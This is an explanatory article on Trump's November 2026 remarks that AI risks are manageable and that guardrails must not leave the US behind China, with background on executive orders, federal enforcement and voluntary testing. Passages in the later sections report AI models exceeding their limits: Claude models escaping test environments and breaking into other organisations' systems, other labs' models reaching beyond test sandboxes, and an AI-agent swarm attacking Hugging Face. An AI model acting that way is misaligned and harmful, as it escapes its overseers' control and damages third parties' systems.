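# Trump's November 2026 position on AI guardrails and competition with China

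## What did Trump say about AI guardrails and China in November 2026?

In a CBS "60 Minutes" interview on 8 November 2026, US President Donald Trump said that the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are manageable. He said he does not mind guardrails on AI as long as they do not leave the United States well behind China, which he said has none. He did not name a specific law, agency rule or technical measure.

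The interviewer was Ross Douthat, a correspondent for the programme. Five days earlier, Trump's Republican Party had lost both houses of Congress, which CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) called an "extraordinary midterm repudiation". Douthat asked about that defeat first, and AI was one of many other subjects, including the economy and the wars in Iran and Ukraine (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, 2026). Because Democrats will control the next Congress, a new AI law would need their votes, and it would also need Trump's assent unless Congress could override his veto.

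### Guardrails, frontier models and superintelligence

Trump did not say what kind of guardrails he meant. In arguments about AI, the word covers any rule or technical safeguard meant to limit harm, such as a law requiring companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before they sell it, or a filter that a company builds into its chatbot to block requests for help with a bomb. A filter may take a developer little time, while a testing law could delay a release for weeks or months.

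A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, meaning that the same model can do tasks as different as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. Much of the argument about guardrails concerns frontier models, because new dangerous abilities tend to appear in them first. People also usually compare these models when they ask which country is ahead. The US lead in frontier models is how far the best American ones are ahead of the best Chinese ones, which analysts usually measure in months.

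Superintelligence normally means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, but Trump uses the word, or the initials "SI", for AI in general. In September 2026 the White House said that he and Xi Jinping, China's leader, had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Justice Department now uses the new term too, even for software from 2024 that was not superintelligence in the usual sense. On 5 November it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to deal with unlawful uses of the technology, including fraud, and an indictment of three foreign nationals who allegedly used "SI" to impersonate executives and lawyers. The scheme cost companies more than $129 million between 2024 and 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed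 AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026).

Trump did not use the new term consistently. Wilkins (2026), in *Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head of a Top AI Lab*, points out that he said "AI" at one point in the interview and later claimed to be officially replacing it with "super intelligence". It is safest to read Trump's "SI" as meaning AI in general.

### The exchange with Douthat

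*Trump Claims His Administration Threatened to Jail AI Executive* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Trump called himself an "AI bull", borrowing the stock market term for someone who expects prices to rise. He described Xi as all in on superintelligence and said China was one year behind the United States. Given how Trump uses the word "superintelligence", the remark about Xi probably means that China's leadership has committed itself heavily to AI. It is weak evidence that Beijing is trying to build a machine that outthinks everyone.

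Douthat asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI in order to stay ahead of China. Trump replied that the dangers are manageable, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). His reply did not address whether staying ahead would justify the risks, an idea that came from Douthat's question.

On the risk itself, Yildirim quotes Trump as saying, "I think the risk is not nearly as real as they talked ..." He did not say who "they" were. The most likely candidates are people at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, wrote that employees there "earnestly" believed AI could kill all of humanity within a decade, and put the chance at more than 10%. Shortly afterwards its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the pace of development was unsafe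 and urged the industry to slow down while governments helped set up stronger safeguards.

If Trump was answering them, "the risk" means human extinction or something near it. He may instead have meant AI risk in the ordinary sense, which also includes fraud and hacking. His example points towards the ordinary sense. He described an unnamed AI executive being warned about jail, which concerns a person's conduct rather than a model escaping its makers' control.

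Trump also said he would be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety. He did not mention a bill or commit to anything beyond talks, such as signing a law.

"I don't mind guardrails," Trump said, "but I don't want to put us in a deep second position". He meant second to China, which he said has no guardrails.

Reporters interpreted Trump's remark differently. Reuters took it as a sign of some openness to safeguards from a president who had preferred to let technology companies police themselves, but added that the level he would accept remained unclear. Yildirim concluded that Trump does not believe in strict guardrails. The remark can be read either way. People say "I don't mind" about something that someone else wants, so Trump might not oppose a safeguard that legislators put forward, but the remark gives no reason to expect him to propose one.

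### Five claims in a few sentences

Trump's answer runs together several claims that need different kinds of support:

- People who warn about AI exaggerate the risk.
- The risk is manageable.
- Safeguards are acceptable.
- Safeguards must not put the United States behind China in AI. This requirement is called Trump's condition from here on.
- China has no guardrails.

Trump made factual claims about the size of the risk, about managing it and about China, and evidence can support or contradict them. His conditional acceptance of safeguards was a statement of policy.

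Trump called the risk both "exaggerated" and "manageable", but these are separate claims. The first is about the size of the danger, and the second is about whether anyone can reduce it. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 1%, not Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Trump would then be right that the risk is exaggerated, by a factor of more than ten, but there would still be a 1% chance that everybody dies, and we still might not know how to reduce it. Now suppose Hubinger's figure is correct, but careful testing could cut the chance to one in ten thousand. The risk would then be manageable, even though nobody had exaggerated it.

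It is consistent to believe both that the warnings are overblown and that the risk is manageable, since a smaller risk is often easier to manage. But evidence for one claim can be mistaken for evidence for the other. Whether the warnings are overblown depends on what current models can do, how they behave and how fast they are improving. To show that the risk is manageable, one would need to look at the safeguards, including whether tests catch dangerous abilities and whether anyone has the power to stop a release when they do.

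The two claims also lead to different policies. The government can do less if the danger is mostly exaggerated, but a real and manageable danger requires someone to manage it, with guardrails of some kind. Trump's tolerance of guardrails therefore fits better with "manageable" than with "exaggerated". His claim that the risk *can* be managed would be true even if nobody were managing it now.

Trump had avoided the question of whether to accept risk for the sake of the race, but his condition means that he did accept some in cases where safety and the United States' position conflict. It rules out any safeguard that would make the country lose its place, even one that would remove a serious danger. He may think that such cases never arise because an adequate safeguard will never set the country back that far. That view is coherent and would make the condition harmless, but it is a much stronger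 claim than "the risk can be managed", and he offered nothing to support it.

### "Second" and "a deep second"

Press accounts of the interview differ on Trump's condition for accepting safeguards. EconoTimes wrote that he would accept them if they did not put the United States behind China, which rules out second place entirely. Reuters quoted the words "a deep second position", which might allow the country to be slightly behind.

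If the US leads by *L* months, a safeguard delays American developers by *c* months, and Chinese developers keep their previous pace, the US lead becomes *L* − *c* months. The strict test, "not second", requires *c* to be no greater than *L*. The looser test, "not a deep second", requires *c* to be no greater than *L* + *d*, where *d* is the largest deficit in months that does not count as deep. Trump's figure of one year makes *L* equal to 12. The delays below are hypothetical and show where the two tests give different results.

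| Delay from the safeguard | US position afterwards | "Not second" | "Not a deep second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months ahead | passes | passes |
| 14 months | 2 months behind | fails | passes, unless 2 months is already "deep" |
| 36 months | 24 months behind | fails | fails, unless *d* is 24 months or more |

The top row matters most in practice. A safeguard that shortens the lead without ending it passes both tests. Trump did not add a third, stricter requirement that the United States give up none of its lead. If China is a year behind, his condition allows a good deal of regulation.

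Safeguards that slow work continuously fare worse in this calculation than those that cause a single delay. If rules permanently slowed American progress by 10%, the lead would shrink by about 1.2 months a year, and a 12-month lead would be gone in ten years. Such rules would pass at first but eventually fail under either version. Trump did not say over what period he would judge them.

Trump probably meant the looser test, because he used the word "deep". But he was answering aloud on television and may have used the word only for emphasis. He talks about winning, and may never have considered whether a narrow second place would be bearable. It would be unwise to base a policy on that one word.

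Trump's claim that China has no guardrails also affects how much regulation his condition permits. If the claim is true, an American safeguard that delays developers sets the United States back relative to China by the full length of the delay. If Chinese rules also delay Chinese developers, the United States falls behind by less, and a safeguard that would otherwise fail his condition could meet it. The condition can apply whether or not he is right about China, because it concerns the two countries' relative position.

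All of this depends on how one measures who is ahead. Trump did not give a measure, or a figure for "deep." Possible measures include scores on standard tests of AI models, the number of people and firms that use each country's systems, and what each country's armed forces can do with AI. The same country might not lead on all of them.

Trump also did not say who would decide. To apply the condition before adopting a safeguard, officials would have to forecast how long it would delay American companies and what Chinese companies would do in the meantime. To apply it afterwards, they would have to separate the safeguard's effect from other things that can affect the gap between the two countries, such as the supply of chips and electricity or a research advance in a Chinese laboratory. Officials could argue that a proposed rule would or would not put the country in second place depending on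 whether they liked the rule, and nothing Trump told Douthat would settle the disagreement.

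## What had Trump said and done about AI rules before?

Trump had already said in July and September 2026 that AI could have some guardrails, and both times he wanted to protect the US position against China. In September he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president. His official actions changed more slowly than his remarks. In 2025 he removed federal AI rules and tried to stop states from enforcing theirs. In June 2026 he signed an order that invites developers to show the government their frontier models before release.

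### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. President Joe Biden signed one in October 2023 that imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

Three days later, Trump signed its replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which placed no duties on developers. He declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Trump justified the order on the grounds of American leadership in general, and it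 does not mention China.

The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks was among those who signed it. *Winning the Race* compares AI to the space race and says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan consists of recommendations, 90 by Gizmodo's count. Those on regulation mostly aim to remove it. Agencies were to repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give that state money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was to review the investigations it had begun under Biden in case they burdened AI companies.

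Several of the plan's recommendations concerned China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, was to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Intelligence agencies were to gather information on foreign frontier projects. The plan also called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and enforcing export controls on chips more strictly. On its web page about the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House complained that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly built out its grid. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described the policy as focused on American supremacy in the race with China.

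The plan did include sections on evaluating frontier models for national security dangers, on biosecurity, and on research into understanding and controlling AI systems. But none of this bound companies. CAISI cannot issue regulations, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out, although its findings could lead other agencies to write some. Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under Biden, saw a "bright line" between the two administrations and accused Trump's of casting away what the public needs for AI to be safe (Michigan Public, 2025).

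### The order against state AI laws

In the July plan, the White House wrote that the federal government "should also not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws", as long as they did not unduly restrict innovation. Less than four months later, on 18 November 2025, Trump posted that overregulation by the states was threatening a "Major Growth Engine" of the economy (Bussey, 2025, *Trump calls for federal AI standards, end to state 'patchwork' regulations*). He wanted one federal standard instead.

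On 11 December he signed an order to that end. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The aim was preemption, which means that federal law or policy overrides state laws. A president cannot do this to a state law simply by signing an order. Congress has to pass a statute, or an agency has to act under powers that Congress has given it. So Trump told his officials to put pressure on the states in other ways while they prepared a bill:

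- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, and agencies could make other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its law.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. The FTC was to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
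- Two White House advisers were to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt state laws in conflict with Trump's policy.

The draft legislation was to leave alone state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, and state governments' own use of AI. Officials could add other topics to this list, which did not include state laws about dangerous abilities in frontier models.

Trump again gave the race as his reason, though he did not name China. He wrote that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win a race "with adversaries for supremacy". Sacks made the same argument a month later, saying that with 1,200 different state AI laws, "I worry that we could lose the AI race" (Fortune, 2026).

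Trump's specific objections to state laws in the order have little to do with a race against China. He said that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some states force ideological bias into models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. These may be good reasons for a single national standard. But to support his argument about China, he would have to estimate how much state laws slow the few large companies that build most frontier models, and he gave no estimate.

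Even then, Trump supported some rules. He asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would protect children, respect copyright and prevent censorship. He did not list addressing catastrophic risk among its purposes.

### The order on frontier models

In 2026, worries about hacking moved the federal government back towards testing AI models. PBS News reported that banks and other institutions had become worried about how good new models were at finding security holes in software. White House officials spent weeks discussing an order to address such concerns, according to Shivaram (2026).

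Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he called the event off a few hours before. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says he reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and from Sacks, who had already left his post as AI adviser.

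The May test was stricter than the one Trump gave Douthat in November because it would rule out a safeguard that shortened the lead without ending it.

On 2 June he signed an order after all. It is unclear how much his objections had changed it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the shelved draft "nearly identical" to the signed one, while Mitchell called it broader. The signed order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Both accounts could be right if officials had already cut the 90 days before the May ceremony.

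Trump gave agencies until 1 August to design the arrangements for this early access (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). He also told them to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, and told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Companies can decline to take part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order disclaims any intent to create a mandatory licensing or permit system. Trump opened the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, by crediting American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

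Lawyers disagreed somewhat about how new this was. Davis Wright Tremaine saw "a marked change" from a largely hands-off approach. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* was more cautious, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to CAISI for security testing. The order added a formal procedure, a suggested 30-day period and the president's signature.

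Five months before Trump told Douthat that he did not mind guardrails, he signed a guardrail that easily met the condition he would later set. Even if every company took part and each release slipped by the full 30 days, the delay would be much shorter than the one-year lead that Trump claimed.

He expressed the same view a month later, on 2 July, when he told CNBC, "You need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible," according to Subramanian's *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but ‘as little as possible’*. He wanted to avoid restrictions that might hamper American companies competing with China. By August he sounded more hostile. He told Punchbowl News that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’*.

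### The September calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei cited the attack in his essay of 12 September, along with AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as quoted in the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026).

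Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with him that weekend. Altman asked the government to help with international coordination and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This view is close to the opposite of Trump's condition, which lets competition limit how much safety the country may have.

The next day, 13 September, a reporter at the Irish Open golf tournament, held at Trump's resort in Doonbeg, asked him whether the industry should slow down or the government should regulate it. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," Trump said, but he blamed "negative forces", which he did not identify, for "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help with the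 risks. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports these remarks and adds that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. The full headline of *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) also said he was "not against some guardrails".

Other Republicans were saying much the same. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", but not if they meant losing the country's advantage over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted action to slow AI development.

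On Monday 14 September, Trump published a series of posts that sounded different. He wrote that the "only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country already had. He called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX". He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He also wondered why an industry's leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), he also claimed that the industry was already regulated.

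The same day, Trump called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, described the day as a "sharp escalation" of the administration's long opposition to AI regulation. Trump had accused Democrats of stoking the panic and had listed fears about AI as a hoax, alongside climate change and his own impeachments.

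NBC News reported these remarks about eight weeks before the Douthat interview, under a headline that Trump says AI needs no guardrails and calls the concerns "a hoax". NBC4 Washington (2026), the network's station in the capital, ran what appears to be the same report with a photograph from the Ireland trip, and it was online by 14 September. Someone who sees the report without a date could easily take it for a retraction of what Trump later told Douthat, that he did not mind guardrails.

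### Was November a change?

| Date in 2026 | Where | On guardrails | On China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | To reporters in the Oval Office | Calls off the order on frontier models | Nothing should get in the way of the US lead |
| 2 July | CNBC interview | Some, but as little as possible | Restrictions could hamper US companies |
| 13 September | To reporters in Ireland | "We can put guardrails" | The US leads and should stay ahead |
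| 14 September | Social media posts | AI needs only a strong and smart president | China alone is happy about the campaign against AI |
| 8 November | "60 Minutes" interview | "I don't mind guardrails" | The US must not be "a deep second"; China has no guardrails |

On the main point, Trump repeated in the November interview what he had said on 2 July and 13 September, when he also accepted some guardrails, named none, and wanted to protect the country's position against China. Reuters saw a new openness to safeguards in the interview. That is right compared with his posts of 14 September, but hard to maintain given the earlier remarks.

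Some details did change. In September he blamed Democrats for the panic, but in November he offered to work with them. He had said that the dangers "won't happen", but now said they were "not nearly as real" as others claimed, conceding that there was some danger to manage. He also relaxed his standard for competing with China. In May he wanted nothing to get in the way of the US lead, and in Ireland he still wanted to keep it, but by November he ruled out only a deep second place.

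Trump did not say in any of the earlier remarks in the table that China has no guardrails. That claim also fits poorly with his statement in May that he had discussed "standard" AI guardrails with Xi. Gizmodo objected at the time that no standard guardrails exist.

Trump's softer tone in November is weak evidence of a new view, because he had gone from "we can put guardrails" to "hoax" in a single day in September, eight weeks earlier. The election may have caused the change, since he now needs Democratic votes to pass any AI law. But he had also met Xi in the meantime and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, which might explain it equally well. The setting may matter too. He accepted some guardrails when interviewers or reporters asked him about them, and was most hostile in his own posts and before a friendly audience of technology investors.

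If Trump's policy on frontier models changed in 2026, it most likely changed on 2 June, when he signed the order on early access. His interview with Douthat did not alter any official text. The December 2025 order still commits the government to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and officials who followed those words strictly would reject safeguards that Trump's answer in the interview would allow.

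The angriest and the mildest of these statements both describe the president or his officials stepping in against a particular company, without any general rule. On 14 September Trump presented himself as the guardrail, and as proof he wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In November his example of managing the risk was a warning about jail to an unnamed executive. When Trump says he does not mind guardrails, he may mean this kind of intervention at least as much as a law.

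## Who would manage the risks, and with what powers?

Trump argued in the interview that the Justice Department could manage the risks of AI. The department can prosecute people who use AI to commit crimes, but no federal law makes it a crime simply to build or release a dangerous model. Other agencies test models, investigate companies and ask them to hold back certain work. Companies can refuse most of these requests, and no agency has a general power to stop a release.

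### The jail warning

Trump gave one example of the department at work. Somebody "was reported to us to be doing something bad with AI", he said, and "we" called to warn him, "Get ready to go to jail." According to Wilkins, Trump added that the callers told the person to go home and kiss his wife and children goodnight, because he was going to jail in the morning. Another detail appears in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* (2026), presumably a reference to prison uniforms. Trump said the person then changed course. When Douthat asked whether this was a leader at a major AI company, Trump replied, "One of the big ..."

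He left out almost everything that would let someone check the story. EconoTimes pointed out that he did not name the person or the company, describe the behaviour, or say who made the call or when. He said he doubted the behaviour was malicious, though it might have been.

Reporters who covered the interview cited no official or company confirming the call, and no matching investigation, charge or court record. The Justice Department announced its AI task force three days before the broadcast but did not connect it to any such warning. Wilkins tried to identify the executive from the mention of a wife and children. He ruled out a few well-known names and concluded that going further would be guesswork.

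The lack of a record is only weak evidence that the call never happened. If officials threatened an executive in private and the executive gave way, neither side would have much reason to publicise it, and no court would have a file. But without a record, the story does little to support Trump's claim that the risk can be managed, because outsiders can't tell whether the warning stopped something dangerous or trivial.

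### What could prosecutors charge?

Officials cannot jail a person merely for doing something bad. A federal arrest requires probable cause to believe that the person has committed a crime, and a judge has to review it promptly. So the threat had legal force only if an existing law covered the conduct. Several might have:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer intentionally, or to damage one by sending it harmful code.
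- The wire fraud law covers schemes to get money or property by deception over electronic networks. An executive who lied to investors about a product could break it.
- Another law forbids knowingly making false statements to federal officials, for example about the results of a safety test.
- Export control law makes it a crime to wilfully send restricted technology, such as advanced chips, to China without a licence.

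Trump's June 2026 order gives priority to hacking cases, including those against people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). But the laws are mostly old. Dirty Static's *Government Renames AI, Launches Task Force* (2026) points out that the department polices AI fraud and hacking under statutes written long before the government began calling the technology "super intelligence". Congress passed a law in 2025 against publishing sexual deepfakes, but it does not address how dangerous a frontier model is.

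These laws generally require that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, but not with malice. An executive who knowingly exported restricted chips could go to prison even if they bore no ill will towards anyone, but one whose model accidentally broke into another company's computers during a test probably could not. This gap is serious because such break-ins have happened. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, and they would struggle to show that any person intended what it did.

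If Trump's story is true, either officials had evidence of a real crime and let the suspect off for changing course, or they threatened someone they had no grounds to arrest. In the second case, such threats would work only until an executive with a good lawyer refused to comply.

### The Justice Department's two jobs

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its aim is to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). That phrase describes fraudsters and hackers, but not a careless developer or a model that does something its developer never intended.

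The task force has also taken over the unit that sues states over their AI laws, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump ordered that unit's creation in December 2025. The Justice Department has already intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury notes. So the officials Trump expects to manage AI risks are also trying to remove state rules written to manage some of those risks.

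Dille adds that the task force is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced the Force on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him as wanting it to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI.

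On 3 December the department published guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026). This is the one thing the department has done that resembles setting rules in advance. A compliance programme is a company's internal rules and checks for keeping its staff within the law, and prosecutors consider it when they decide whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, said the department can better protect people when companies "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". Scoping an agent's authority means limiting what an AI system may do on its own, such as which accounts it can open.

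This gives companies a reason to take precautions, but that reason is only as strong as their fear of prosecution. A developer that ignored the guidance and released a dangerous model would not face prosecution if it had broken no law.

### Testing before release

Pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities before its developer offers it to the public. CAISI does this under voluntary agreements. It signed the first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave its staff access to major new models before and after release to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards and tell the company what they found.

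The tests can be useful. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's staff had found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

But CAISI cannot make a company act on test results. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published their tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. In most cases, the American testers got past the safeguards they examined. The decision to release the model was Anthropic's, and it may have been reasonable, since the model's dangerous abilities were modest by today's standards.

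The 30-day early access under the June 2026 order is a second channel. The Treasury and the Departments of War and Homeland Security run it through agencies that include the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, according to DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026). The White House went over the finished arrangements with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The terms include confidentiality and protection for the companies' intellectual property, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026).

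Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) treats the arrangement as formally voluntary but significant in practice, because the NSA runs classified benchmarks and the government manages the review period. A company that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse. But the order creates no licensing system, so a developer could still release a model that did badly on the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot see what the benchmarks measure or what score would worry the government, because they are classified.

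### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign, although it has submitted models to CAISI.

Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
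2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

A large bank has a similar structure, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee over them. It also has a government supervisor who can examine its books and order changes. The accord provides for no such supervisor and creates no new legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves.

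Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called this industry self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The signers disagreed on how much it had settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, for the White House, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

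The accord does address a real weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, a board committee that hears directly from the people running the controls might have intervened, though it would still have been part of OpenAI's own board.

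The auditors also need a standard to audit against. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so in September the audits had no common standard yet.

### The FTC's demands and the NSA's request

The FTC has more power over an unwilling company. It can investigate practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers and demand documents and testimony. A company can ask the commission to narrow a demand or resist it in court, but a judge can order the company to comply.

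In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

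The FTC can sometimes act before anyone is injured, because a practice counts as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The law on deception might also give the accord some force. If a company told customers that outside auditors check its safety controls, and no auditor did, the FTC could treat that as a false claim. It has brought many such cases over broken privacy promises. It is less clear how consumer law would apply to a model that a company uses only internally, or to dangers to people who never bought the product.

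In early December the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

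The NSA is an intelligence agency and does not regulate AI companies, so its request had no legal force of its own. The request is still the best recent example of officials trying to deal with a danger before anyone is hurt, but they could act only because the companies had chosen to tell them.

### Is anyone managing the risks?

| Tool | Who starts it | Can a company refuse? | Before or after harm? | Public? |
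|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | Federal prosecutors | No | Usually after | Yes, once prosecutors file charges openly |
| Private warning, as in Trump's story | Unknown; Trump said "we" | Yes, at the risk of prosecution | Either | No |
| CAISI testing | CAISI and the developer, by agreement | Yes | Mostly before | Some results |
| Early access under the June order | The developer | Yes | Before | No; the benchmarks are classified |
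| White House accord | The companies | Yes, without legal penalty | Mostly before | The text is; audit results need not be |
| FTC inquiry | The FTC | Not if a court enforces the demand | Usually after, but likely harm is enough | Usually not at first; the FTC confirmed this one |
| NSA request | The NSA | Yes | Before | Only through the press |

Companies can refuse nearly all of the tools for preventing harm. The government can compel them mainly through prosecutors and the FTC, which usually act after something has gone wrong.

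This is tolerable for ordinary crime, and Trump has a fair case there. Prosecutors know how to deal with fraud, as the indictment of 5 November shows. But even in that case the delay was harmful, since the alleged scheme had begun in 2024.

The claim is weaker for dangers that come from the models themselves. Government staff can test a frontier model and may well find a dangerous ability, but only the developer can decide to withhold the model. So far developers have disclosed many of their own failures, and none of the incidents that Mascellino describes was a catastrophe. This is some evidence that companies manage the risk, but not much evidence that the government does.

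### Punishing harm or setting rules in advance

Case-by-case enforcement can begin immediately under existing laws, while a new rule may take years to write. It places no burden on companies that have done nothing wrong, so it hardly slows American developers and easily meets Trump's condition. Officials also do not have to guess which dangers will matter. A detailed rule written in 2024 might have missed the swarms of agents that caused widespread concern in 2026.

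The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He was writing about lawsuits, but much of his reasoning also applies to prosecution. Punishing harm afterwards works better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and it saves the expense of supervising everyone. Rules set in advance work better when those responsible could not pay for all the harm or would probably escape a penalty. AI developers know far more about their models than officials do. But no company could pay for a pandemic that its model helped someone start, and imprisoning its chief executive would not undo the deaths.

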